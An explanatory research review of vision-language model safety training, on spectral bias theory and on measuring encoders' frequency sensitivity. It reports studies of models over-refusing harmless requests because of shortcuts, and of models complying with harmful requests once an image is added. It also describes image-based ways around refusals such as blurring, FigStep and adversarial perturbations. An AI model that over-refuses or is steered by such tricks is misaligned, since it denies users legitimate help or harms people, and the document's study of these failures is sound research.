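# Spectral bias in vision encoders and the robustness of multimodal safety training

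## How a vision-language model reads an image and learns to refuse

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and operate computer screens. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, including those where some or all of the harm is in the image. It is less clear what determines whether a model refuses. This may depend on what the image shows, but it may also depend on low-level image statistics. These are properties that a program can compute from the pixels without recognising anything, such as average colour, contrast or the amount of fine texture.

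If refusals depend on fine texture, anyone can prevent them by blurring or recompressing a picture, and the model will also refuse harmless pictures whose texture triggers refusal. The suspicion that they do comes partly from work on spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit slowly varying functions first. However, "frequency" in that theory describes the function being learned, not the image.

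### From pixels to an answer

A photograph reaches a VLM as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Gemma 3, a Google model whose trained parameters anyone can download, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each containing 588 numbers. Its vision encoder, a network called SigLIP with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect the dog around it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain. A projector, here a single linear map, converts these to the length of the vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the resulting image tokens together with the tokens of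 the user's text and writes its answer one token at a time.

Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and a small two-layer network that merges each block of four patch vectors into one token. The same picture becomes 784 image tokens, by the count in *VTCBench* (2025). Each token therefore covers a square 32 pixels wide, compared with 56 pixels in Gemma 3. The width alone doesn't determine how much detail reaches the language model, because a long vector can hold a good deal of information about the texture inside its square. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Information from the encoder's earlier layers can thus reach the language model without passing through the later ones.

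Developers seldom build these parts from scratch. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, names CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images to their captions. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe joining a pretrained SigLIP-2 encoder to a fully trained language model in three stages. They first trained the projector on 2.0 million samples, with everything else frozen. They then trained all the parts together on 62.8 million samples of single-image tasks. Only the last stage included dedicated safety data, among 3.2 million samples that also covered long documents and sets of several images.

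### How safety fine-tuning teaches refusal

Safety fine-tuning is further training on two kinds of example: harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training reduces as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

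Here x_h is a harmful request and y_r its refusal, x_b is a harmless request and y_a its answer, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of pair. In the simplest version, ℓ is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the target response, summed over its tokens. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the target slightly more probable. With only about 5% refusal pairs in the training data, a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026).

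The formula does not define harm. The loss falls whenever the model produces the right kind of response, whatever feature of the request it relied on. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", which are paired with a refusal in the training data just as the fraud is. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful element from training requests, then gave the harmless remainders to a version of Llama 3 that had already been altered to remove its refusals. Before safety fine-tuning, the model refused 3.63% of them. After training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), it refused all of them, and with harmless examples in the mix (α = 0.2), it still refused 71.37%. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Here it was caused by a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training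 data but is not what the label is about. The experiment involved no images, but the formula stays the same when x includes a picture, so colour or texture could become a shortcut in the same way.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised training of this kind with training on written-out reasoning and with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Across three language models, both the training method and the data changed how the model computed a refusal internally. A result about one VLM's refusals may therefore not hold for a VLM trained differently.

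Most of the examples used in safety training are text. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), a VLM usually inherits its refusals from its language model and gets little safety training of its own, because unsafe images with matching requests are much harder to collect than unsafe text. *Shieldstral* (2026), which built a safety classifier rather than training refusals, assembled 45.2 million text samples from open sources but only 4.5 million with images, and it reached the second number by adding general-purpose photographs as safe examples. Public collections of unsafe images were few, small and narrow in coverage, and a language model cannot write more images as it can write more text.

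The evidence conflicts on whether refusals learned from text carry over to images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced the image-and-text safety dataset VLGuard, found that text-only safety data improved behaviour on a text benchmark but not on VLGuard or FigStep, a test that writes the harmful request into the image. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), however, removing harmful behaviour with text examples alone brought the success rate of attacks below 8%, with or without an image. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers models that also take audio, supports the first finding, since safety training helped most on the kind of input it had used and much less on others.

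D'Incà and colleagues offer a reason why both camps could be partly right. They defined the refusal direction as a model's average internal activity on text requests it refused minus its average on requests it accepted. When they amplified this direction while three VLMs processed pictures, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers. But they also refused safe pictures, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. The researchers traced this to a component that all pictures share, regardless of what they show. When they estimated this component from randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted it, safe and unsafe pictures separated better.

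### Spatial frequency and filters

To test for "fine texture", it must first be defined, which can be done with the Fourier transform. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is how fast brightness or colour changes across the image.

Two rows of four pixels can have the same average and contrast and differ only in how often they switch between light and dark. With 1 for light and −1 for dark, row A is 1, 1, −1, −1 (a light half and a dark half), and row B is 1, −1, 1, −1 (stripes). Any row of four pixels is a mixture of four basic patterns. Multiplying a row by a pattern, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products shows how strongly they match.

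| Pattern | Score for row A | Score for row B |
|---|---|---|
| No wave: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One wave: 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One wave, shifted by a pixel: 0, 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two waves: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 4 |

Row A contains only the frequency of one wave per row, and it is exactly the sum of the two one-wave patterns. Row B contains only the frequency of two waves per row, which is the highest that four pixels can hold because each wave needs at least one light pixel and one dark one.

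A photograph varies in two directions, so its transform has two frequencies, u waves across the width W and v waves down the height H:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{W-1} \sum_{y=0}^{H-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux/W + vy/H)}$$

The complex exponential combines the two shifted versions of a wave into one number. For row A at one wave, that number is 2 − 2i, where the two 2s are those in the table. Its magnitude gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the wave's position.

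A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones. A simple blur does this imperfectly by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, wrapping round at the end. Row A becomes 1, 0, −1, 0, which is weaker but still recognisable, while row B becomes four zeros. On a photograph of a street, a low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes of the sky, road and cars and removes brickwork, small lettering and camera noise. A high-pass filter keeps what the low-pass filter removes, leaving outlines and texture on a flat grey background. Shrinking an image also works as a low-pass filter. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM common in safety research, takes images 336 pixels wide, so a phone photograph loses most of its finest detail before it reaches the encoder.

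Low-level image features can be low-frequency. Average colour, for example, is a very low-level statistic, and it is the zero-frequency component of the image. Meaning can also depend on high frequencies. A dangerous instruction in small print consists almost entirely of fine detail, so if a model stops refusing it after the image is blurred, the blur may have made the text illegible.

Some experiments change a picture by amounts too small to notice, and researchers state the maximum change to any colour value as a fraction such as 4/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this limit no value changes by more than 4, about 1.6% of the range. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255, where δ is the list of changes on a scale from 0 to 1 and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them, ignoring sign. An adversarial perturbation is a change within such a limit, found by optimisation,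 that alters the model's output. The limit does not restrict frequency. Brightening every pixel by 4 and adding a checkerboard of plus and minus 4 both count as 4/255, though they lie at opposite ends of the frequency range.

### Refusals fall when an image joins the text

Models refuse unsafe requests at different rates when the requests come as text alone and when they come with an image, which is the reason to ask what refusals depend on. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models refused each version of 972 unsafe requests from *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a benchmark that provides every request both as plain text and as text with an image.

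| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

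Zhang and colleagues report these falls with a per cent sign, but they are percentage points, calculated by subtracting one refusal rate from the other. The average fall for the four open models was 31.61 points. In relative terms, the open models lost more than half of their refusals on average, and the two closed models lost just under a third.

One possible explanation is that the models no longer understood the request once part of it moved into an image. The paper reports two checks meant to rule this out. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judged whether the two versions of each unsafe request had the same intent, and found that they did in 97% and 98% of cases, respectively. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the instructions gave the judges only the text part of the image version. In one published example, the text asks for steps to carry out an activity named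 at the bottom of the image, and the words about installing hidden cameras are in the image, so a judge who cannot see it cannot tell what the request is for.

The second check is stronger evidence. GPT-5.4-mini classified the answers that the four open models gave instead of refusing by whether they addressed the original request. Between 83.05% and 97.67% did so at least partly. A model that gives steps for hiding cameras has evidently read the phrase. The check did not cover the two closed models, and most of the LLaVA-NeXT answers that counted addressed the request only partly.

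The exact rates also call for caution, because the same work reports conflicting figures. Elsewhere in it, LLaVA without any added defence refuses 25.39% of 772 unsafe image requests from the same set of 972. That is 196 refusals, whereas 0.62% of the full set is six, so the two figures cannot come from the same answers scored in the same way. LLaVA-NeXT's rate is 4.01% in the first measurement and 29.15% in the second, which would nearly match its text-only rate if that rate stayed the same. Refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision are lower with images than with text alone under either set of figures.

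Using text alone, Zhang and colleagues also found, in the internal activity of the four open models, a direction that separates refused requests from safe ones. When they shifted the activity for 50 safe image requests along this direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them, compared with 0% to 18% for an equally strong shift in an unrelated direction. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when an image is present. But in Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of the text versions of unsafe requests fell inside the region that leads to refusal, compared with 42.59% of the image versions. These measurements do not identify what about adding an image moves requests out of that region.

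Not every model behaves this way. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused more than 90% of directly harmful text requests whatever image came with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when the image was harmful. Qwen3-VL-2B's rate instead rose from 85.6% with no image to between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one.

Refusals may depend on the image's meaning. Some evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which referred to the picture before complying in about half of the cases where a harmful picture turned a refusal into an answer. If so, changing an image's texture, colour or sharpness should not affect a refusal as long as the content stays recognisable, but changing the content should.

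Refusals may instead depend on low-level image statistics, such as fine detail or overall colour. A model could then respond differently to two pictures of the same scene, or the same way to unrelated pictures with matching statistics. The MM-SafetyBench pairs cannot show whether this happens, because adding the image also changed the wording and often moved the harmful phrase out of the text.

The last possibility is that adding any image, almost regardless of its contents, shifts the refusal threshold, meaning how readily the model refuses overall. The behaviour of Qwen3-VL-2B and the shared component that D'Incà and colleagues subtracted are both consistent with this explanation. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests it directly on 17 open-weight models by attaching a blank canvas to both harmful and harmless requests. On a second run, the shift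 was within 0.05 of its first value in 14 of 15 settings. All three influences can operate in the same model, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the other two constant.

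## What spectral bias predicts, and about which kind of frequency

A trained network is a function that maps an image to a number, such as the probability that the model refuses. This function can be written as a sum of waves, as the Fourier transform does for an image, but these waves run through the space of all possible inputs, where each image is a single point. A low-frequency wave gives nearly the same output for all the images in a large region of that space, while a high-frequency wave gives different outputs for images that are almost identical. Function frequency is the frequency of these waves, and spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, favours the low frequencies.

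A function can vary slowly with its input and still depend entirely on fine detail in the image. Spectral bias therefore does not imply that networks learn coarse shapes before fine texture, or that a vision encoder will ignore fine detail.

### The founding experiments

Two groups reported the effect independently in 2018. One of them, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, described an experiment in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* in which they trained a network to map a number between 0 and 1 to a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that range. The network had six layers of 256 units and trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they calculated how much of each wave the network had reproduced. It fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest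 and so contributed far more to the error.

The other group's first paper was *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). In a follow-up, *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The network fitted the three waves in order of frequency, lowest first.

Spectral bias is harder to test on images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a full Fourier transform of the network's function would cover 784 dimensions, too many to compute. Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. In the first, they measured frequencies only along the direction in which the training images vary most. In the second, they smoothed the labels by averaging each image's label with those of images with similar pixel values, then compared how fast the network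 fitted the smoothed part and the remainder. The error on the smoothed part fell faster on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This also held for VGG16, a large convolutional network of the time.

Rahaman and colleagues instead added wave-shaped noise to the MNIST labels. When the noise varied slowly between similar images, the network fitted it readily and performed worse on new digits. When the noise varied quickly, performance on new digits first improved and then worsened, because the network fitted the true labels before the noise. The order of learning can thus protect a network from label errors that vary quickly between similar images, but not from those that vary slowly.

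### Why training fits slow waves first

A simplified model of training explains this order. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let rᵢ be its error on training example i, meaning the output minus the correct value. Training reduces half the sum of the squared errors. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_j r_j \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

where η is the learning rate and ∇f(xⱼ) lists how much the output for example j would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the step is small, multiplying it by the same list for example i gives the change in that example's output. The errors therefore follow

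$$r_i(t+1) = r_i(t) - \eta \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, r_j(t), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

K is the neural tangent kernel, from the 2018 paper *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a correction on one input also changes the output on another. In a very wide network K hardly changes during training, so every step multiplies the errors by the same matrix. One can then split the errors into the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns that the matrix rescales without mixing. If pattern k has eigenvalue λₖ, each step multiplies its size cₖ by 1 − ηλₖ. After t small steps,

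$$c_k(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_k)^t\, c_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta \lambda_k t}\, c_k(0)$$

Each pattern of error shrinks at its own rate, and a pattern with a small eigenvalue shrinks slowly.

Fast waves have small eigenvalues because K is usually largest for similar inputs. The correction at one input is a weighted sum of the errors at inputs around it. If those errors all have the same sign, they add up, but if they alternate in sign, they mostly cancel. The blur in the previous section erased the striped row of pixels for the same reason, although it averaged over neighbouring pixels rather than neighbouring inputs.

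*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The patterns are then sine and cosine waves, and for large k the eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/k². Taking λₖ = 1/k² exactly gives the following figures.

| Waves around the circle, k | λₖ | Error left at ηt = 3 | Error left at ηt = 300 |
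|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 47% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 89% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 97% | 5% |

By the time the error in the slowest wave has fallen by 95%, the error in the tenth has fallen by only 3%. The tenth wave needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same 95% reduction.

To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time until 5% of the error remained. Training time grew as k to the power of 1.94 to 2.15 across shallow, deep and residual networks (networks with connections that skip layers), close to the predicted 2. For inputs on a sphere in three dimensions, the power was about 3. In another of their illustrations, a network fitted a sum of two waves, with k = 4 and k = 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole function after about 22,000. This is about 440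 times as long, whereas k² gives a factor of about 12, so this popular example shows the order of learning but does not confirm the formula.

### What the theorems assume

The exponential decay and the link to frequency depend on different assumptions. For the decay, K must stay nearly constant, which requires a very wide network, a tiny learning rate and parameters that stay close to their random starting values. The theorem Basri and colleagues used requires the width to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples. Ignoring other factors, that is around 10²¹ units for the 1,001 points in their circle experiments. Their shallow networks matched the prediction with only 4,000 units, so the theorem's conditions are much stricter than necessary, at least in simple cases.

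The link to frequency also depends on the data. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that each eigenvector has its own learning rate. They also showed that the fastest-learned patterns are the smoothest, but only by assuming that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result to convolutional and residual networks and to inputs outside the training set. To do so, it defines spectral bias more broadly, as a bias towards the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, whether or not they are smooth.

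Real data are clustered, which changes when a network learns each frequency. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), a network took 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part of its target where training points were sparse. By then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part where they were dense. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that a bias towards low frequencies remains with uneven data, but frequency alone no longer determines what a network learns first.

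Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, show that lower frequencies do not always converge faster, even in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They studied sums of fixed functions in which training adjusts only the coefficients. The order can fail because a single sine wave can have components along several eigenvectors that shrink at different rates, and the paper gives conditions under which lower frequencies do converge faster. It also separates the speed of learning from capacity, the share of a wave that the model can represent at all. A weak response to a high-frequency wave may mean that the model needs more training, or that it lacks the capacity and no amount of training would help.

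The optimiser matters too. Developers often train large models with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, and some now use Muon, which equalises update strength across the directions of a weight matrix. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent separated clusters of points with a straight boundary, while those trained with Adam found a curved boundary closer to the optimal one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent generalised a simple rule to an unseen case, while those trained with Muon did not. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) found that noise from small training batches makes Muon learn features one after another again.

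These results weaken the case for a universal preference for simple solutions, but they do not show that Adam removes spectral bias, because simplicity was measured by the shape of a boundary or the structure of weight matrices, not by function frequency. The sine-wave experiments by Rahaman and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues both used Adam, and the networks still fitted the slow waves first. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) says researchers have also found the bias with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the error's curvature. The strength of the bias varies with the network's activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the bias is weaker with activation functions that have sharp kinks, such as the widely used ReLU.

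Safety fine-tuning also departs from the theorems by starting from a pretrained model instead of random parameters. If the parameters move only a little, the exponential decay may still roughly describe the process. But K then comes from the pretrained model, so its eigenvectors depend on the features that pretraining produced, and none of these theorems gives the eigenvectors' shape.

### A slow function of the finest detail

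Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel by +1 or −1 in a checkerboard pattern and adding up the results. For a greyscale image f(x, y), the score is

$$s(f) = \sum_{x,y} (-1)^{x+y} f(x,y)$$

In an image of even width and height, this is the Fourier coefficient F(W/2, H/2), the highest spatial frequency the image can contain in both directions. The score depends on nothing else in the picture. The simple blur from the previous section reduces it to zero.

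The score is, however, a linear function of the image. If one picture gradually fades into another, the score moves in a straight line from its first value to its last, and no function that changes at all is smoother than that. A model that refuses whenever this score is high therefore combines a very low function frequency with the highest possible spatial frequency.

The opposite combination is just as easy to construct. Imagine a model that refuses when the average brightness of an image, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255, is odd. Average brightness is the zero spatial frequency, but the answer flips each time it rises by one level. The four possible combinations look like this:

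| | Depends on average brightness | Depends on the checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow function** | Refuse if the image is bright | Refuse if the checkerboard score is high |
| **Fast function** | Refuse if the rounded brightness is odd | Refuse if the rounded checkerboard score is odd |

Spectral bias favours the top row over the bottom row. It does not by itself favour the left column over the right.

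Xu and colleagues make this distinction in their second section, where they specify "response frequency NOT image (or input) frequency". Response frequency is their term for function frequency. They add that a small change to the image, such as an adversarial perturbation, can greatly change the output of a function with strong high frequencies. But a slow function can also be fragile. For example, if the checkerboard score is divided by the number of pixels, adding a checkerboard of plus and minus 4/255 to any image shifts the score by 4/255, provided no pixel is clipped. In a photograph with little fine detail, the score starts near zero, so this barely visible change can decide the outcome.

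Later work has not always distinguished the two kinds of frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) defines both correctly but states that the low-to-high principle holds for both. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses theory about functions and experiments on image content under one heading, "Spectral Bias", and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) applies the term to the spatial frequencies of adversarial images shown to CLIP. He, Hu and colleagues warn in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) that the confusion is widespread. They argue that the spatial frequencies a network learns first depend on the dataset. In natural photographs, the frequencies learned first are often low, because low frequencies dominate the average differences between classes.

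### Where spatial frequency does affect learning

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, make the role of the dataset precise. They studied kernel regression, which behaves like training a very wide network with K held fixed. For a polynomial function of the image, they propose that

$$\lambda \approx c_m \prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

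γᵢ is how much the images in the dataset vary along direction i, αᵢ is the power to which the function raises that direction, m is the sum of these powers, and c_m is a coefficient set by the network's design. The formula closely matched the measured eigenvalues for several combinations of kernels and real image datasets. Ordinary fully connected networks, whose K changes during training, also learned such functions of small photographs in the predicted order.

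For a linear score, m = 1 and the eigenvalue is c₁γ. The checkerboard score is therefore slow to learn only if the images vary little in how much checkerboard they contain. This is true of natural photographs, where the amplitude of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency. The variance then falls with the square of the frequency, so a linear score based on waves ten times finer would take about 100 times as long to learn. The worked example above gave the same factor, but here it comes entirely from the images. The difference would be smaller in a dataset that mixes grainy and smooth images, and would disappear if every frequency band varied equally.

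The formula is a limited guide to VLMs. It applies to kernels that treat all directions in pixel space alike, but an encoder that divides images into patches does not treat them alike. It also describes training from raw pixels, whereas safety fine-tuning works mainly with vectors that a pretrained encoder has computed.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, tested image classifiers while varying the two kinds of frequency separately. They first added noise to the CIFAR-10 training labels as a wave over input space. Networks fitted noise of sufficiently low frequency almost immediately, but had not fitted noise of sufficiently high frequency after 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily. This is spectral bias in the proper sense, in networks far more accurate than those in the original experiments.

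They then kept the function frequency of the noise fixed and changed the direction in which it varied. In one version the label depended on the strength of a broad wave in the image, and in others on the strength of a fine one. The network learned the noise most readily for low, but not zero, spatial frequencies. The researchers offer three explanations but did not determine which is right: training images cover those directions more densely, natural images contain less high-frequency content, or convolutional networks learn low spatial frequencies more easily whatever the data. The first two fit the account by Karkada and colleagues, but the third would be a property of the network itself, which spectral bias does not predict.

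A second method shows that the learned function is smoother in some places than in others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended pairs of photographs in small steps and recorded the network's class probabilities at each step. On CIFAR-10, the function became smoother during training between images of the same class and rougher between images of different classes. This difference in smoothness also widened in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accurate classifiers therefore do learn abrupt changes where these are needed to separate classes.

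### Two predictions for safety fine-tuning

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, so what they imply for safety fine-tuning is inference.

**Models will learn a simple rule early if it separates the refused examples from the answered ones, whatever spatial frequencies it depends on.** Suppose the harmful images in a safety dataset are mostly screenshots with sharp lettering, and the harmless ones are mostly soft photographs. The output of a rule such as "the more sharp edges, the more likely a refusal" changes slowly as the image changes, even though the rule depends on high spatial frequencies. If the harmful images were instead darker on average, an equally simple rule would use the lowest spatial frequency. Both rules are candidate shortcuts under the theory. By the formula of Karkada and colleagues, the model should first learn the property that varies more across the dataset.

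Evidence from image classifiers supports this. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that convolutional networks and vision transformers classify images early in training by simple statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the pixels, and only later use more complex ones. This held even in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a setting closer to fine-tuning. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), researchers edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Networks early in training assigned the edited images to the second class.

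Simple statistics, such as the mean and covariance of pixel values, can capture fine detail as well as coarse structure. Covariance measures how strongly pairs of pixels vary together, including neighbouring pixels, so it contains information about the energy in every spatial frequency band. A network that uses only the mean and covariance can therefore still detect grain, sharpness or compression artefacts.

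A model may later lose a shortcut it learned early. The classifiers in the 2024 experiments lost their ability to classify images from simple statistics alone, but those statistics do not separate CIFAR-10's classes well, so relying on them left large errors for training to reduce. In the derivation above, every parameter update is a sum of terms multiplied by the remaining errors. If a shortcut already gives nearly the right output for every example in a safety dataset, those errors are small and the model learns little else. The over-refusal that Xue and colleagues found after training on harmful requests alone is consistent with this.

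*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, raises a competing explanation for early shortcuts. Networks may favour patterns that occur often, and slow functions and simple statistics may happen to describe common patterns in nature. In that case, networks might not learn a simple rule early if it applies to only a few training examples. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how common a rule is while keeping its form fixed.

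**Models will learn a distinction late if a small change to the scene reverses the right answer.** For example, suppose a user photographs a bottle and asks how much to give a child. The model can help if the label reads "cough syrup", but it should refuse to give a dose if the label reads "bleach". The two photographs may differ only in the label's lettering, so the correct response has to change sharply over a short distance in input space, which requires high function frequencies.

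Research on sensitivity in transformers offers indirect support. Sensitivity is the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would flip the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of smoothness for inputs made of separate symbols. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network on parity using 200 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, and it generalised badly to the rest. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer can compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs only with finely balanced parameters. Slightly different parameters usually give a much less sensitive function.

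Noise in the training data may make this worse. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that transformers trained on corrupted inputs generally failed to learn the true function, partly because the best guess from a noisy input is often less sensitive to changes in the input than the true function is. By analogy, if the lettering on many bottles is too blurred to read, the response that minimises the training loss may be the same for every bottle.

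However, one prediction from this line of theory has failed in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, which implies that they should be effectively unable to learn a function called FIRST, but trained transformers learned it at practical input lengths. The second prediction is therefore weaker than the first, and it concerns when a model learns a distinction rather than whether it can.

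It also depends on where one measures the distance between two scenes. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve instead of a circle and found that more petals made fast waves along the curve easier to learn. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a bent curve. A pretrained encoder could have a similar effect if it gives "cough syrup" and "bleach" very different vectors. The distinction would then be easy for the language model, even though the two photographs have almost the same pixels.

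If the encoder gives both labels nearly the same vector, the distinction will be hard to learn no matter how many examples the safety data contain. Fine-tuning may not fix this, since *HAFI-VLM* (2026) found that fine-tuning leaves an encoder's response to different spatial frequencies largely unchanged. A model could answer wrongly about the bottle either because it learns the distinction late in training or because the encoder's output lacks the detail. Telling these causes apart requires measurements on the encoder itself.

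## Measuring which spatial frequencies an encoder is sensitive to

An encoder's frequency sensitivity is how much its output changes when one band of spatial frequencies in the image changes. A classifier outputs a label, so researchers count errors. An encoder such as CLIP outputs a vector, and researchers usually compare the vectors from the original and altered images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can also classify an image by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest.

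Researchers can measure an encoder's sensitivity to a frequency band by adding a random wave to the band, deleting it, changing it very slightly, or searching it for the most damaging change. These methods often give different results for the same model, and some of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as interchangeable.

### Adding noise at one frequency

The simplest test adds a single wave to an image and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did this for each frequency (u, v) in turn:

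$$\tilde f = f + r\,a\,U_{u,v}$$

U is a wave of that frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The number a sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Plotting the error rate for every (u, v), with the lowest frequency in the centre, gives a Fourier heat map.

On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues set a to 15.7. In an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a wave with peaks of about 25/255, roughly six times the 4/255 limit described earlier. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some of these waves cut its accuracy from 76% to below 30%, although a person could still tell what the pictures showed.

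They then tested whether training can remove the sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary training with training on images with added random noise and with adversarial training, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training images. Both alternatives made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. When the test images contained noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinarily trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

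The same trade-off appears with more natural kinds of damage. Noise has more high-frequency energy than a photograph does, and blur removes high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five levels of severity for each kind of damage.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
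|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
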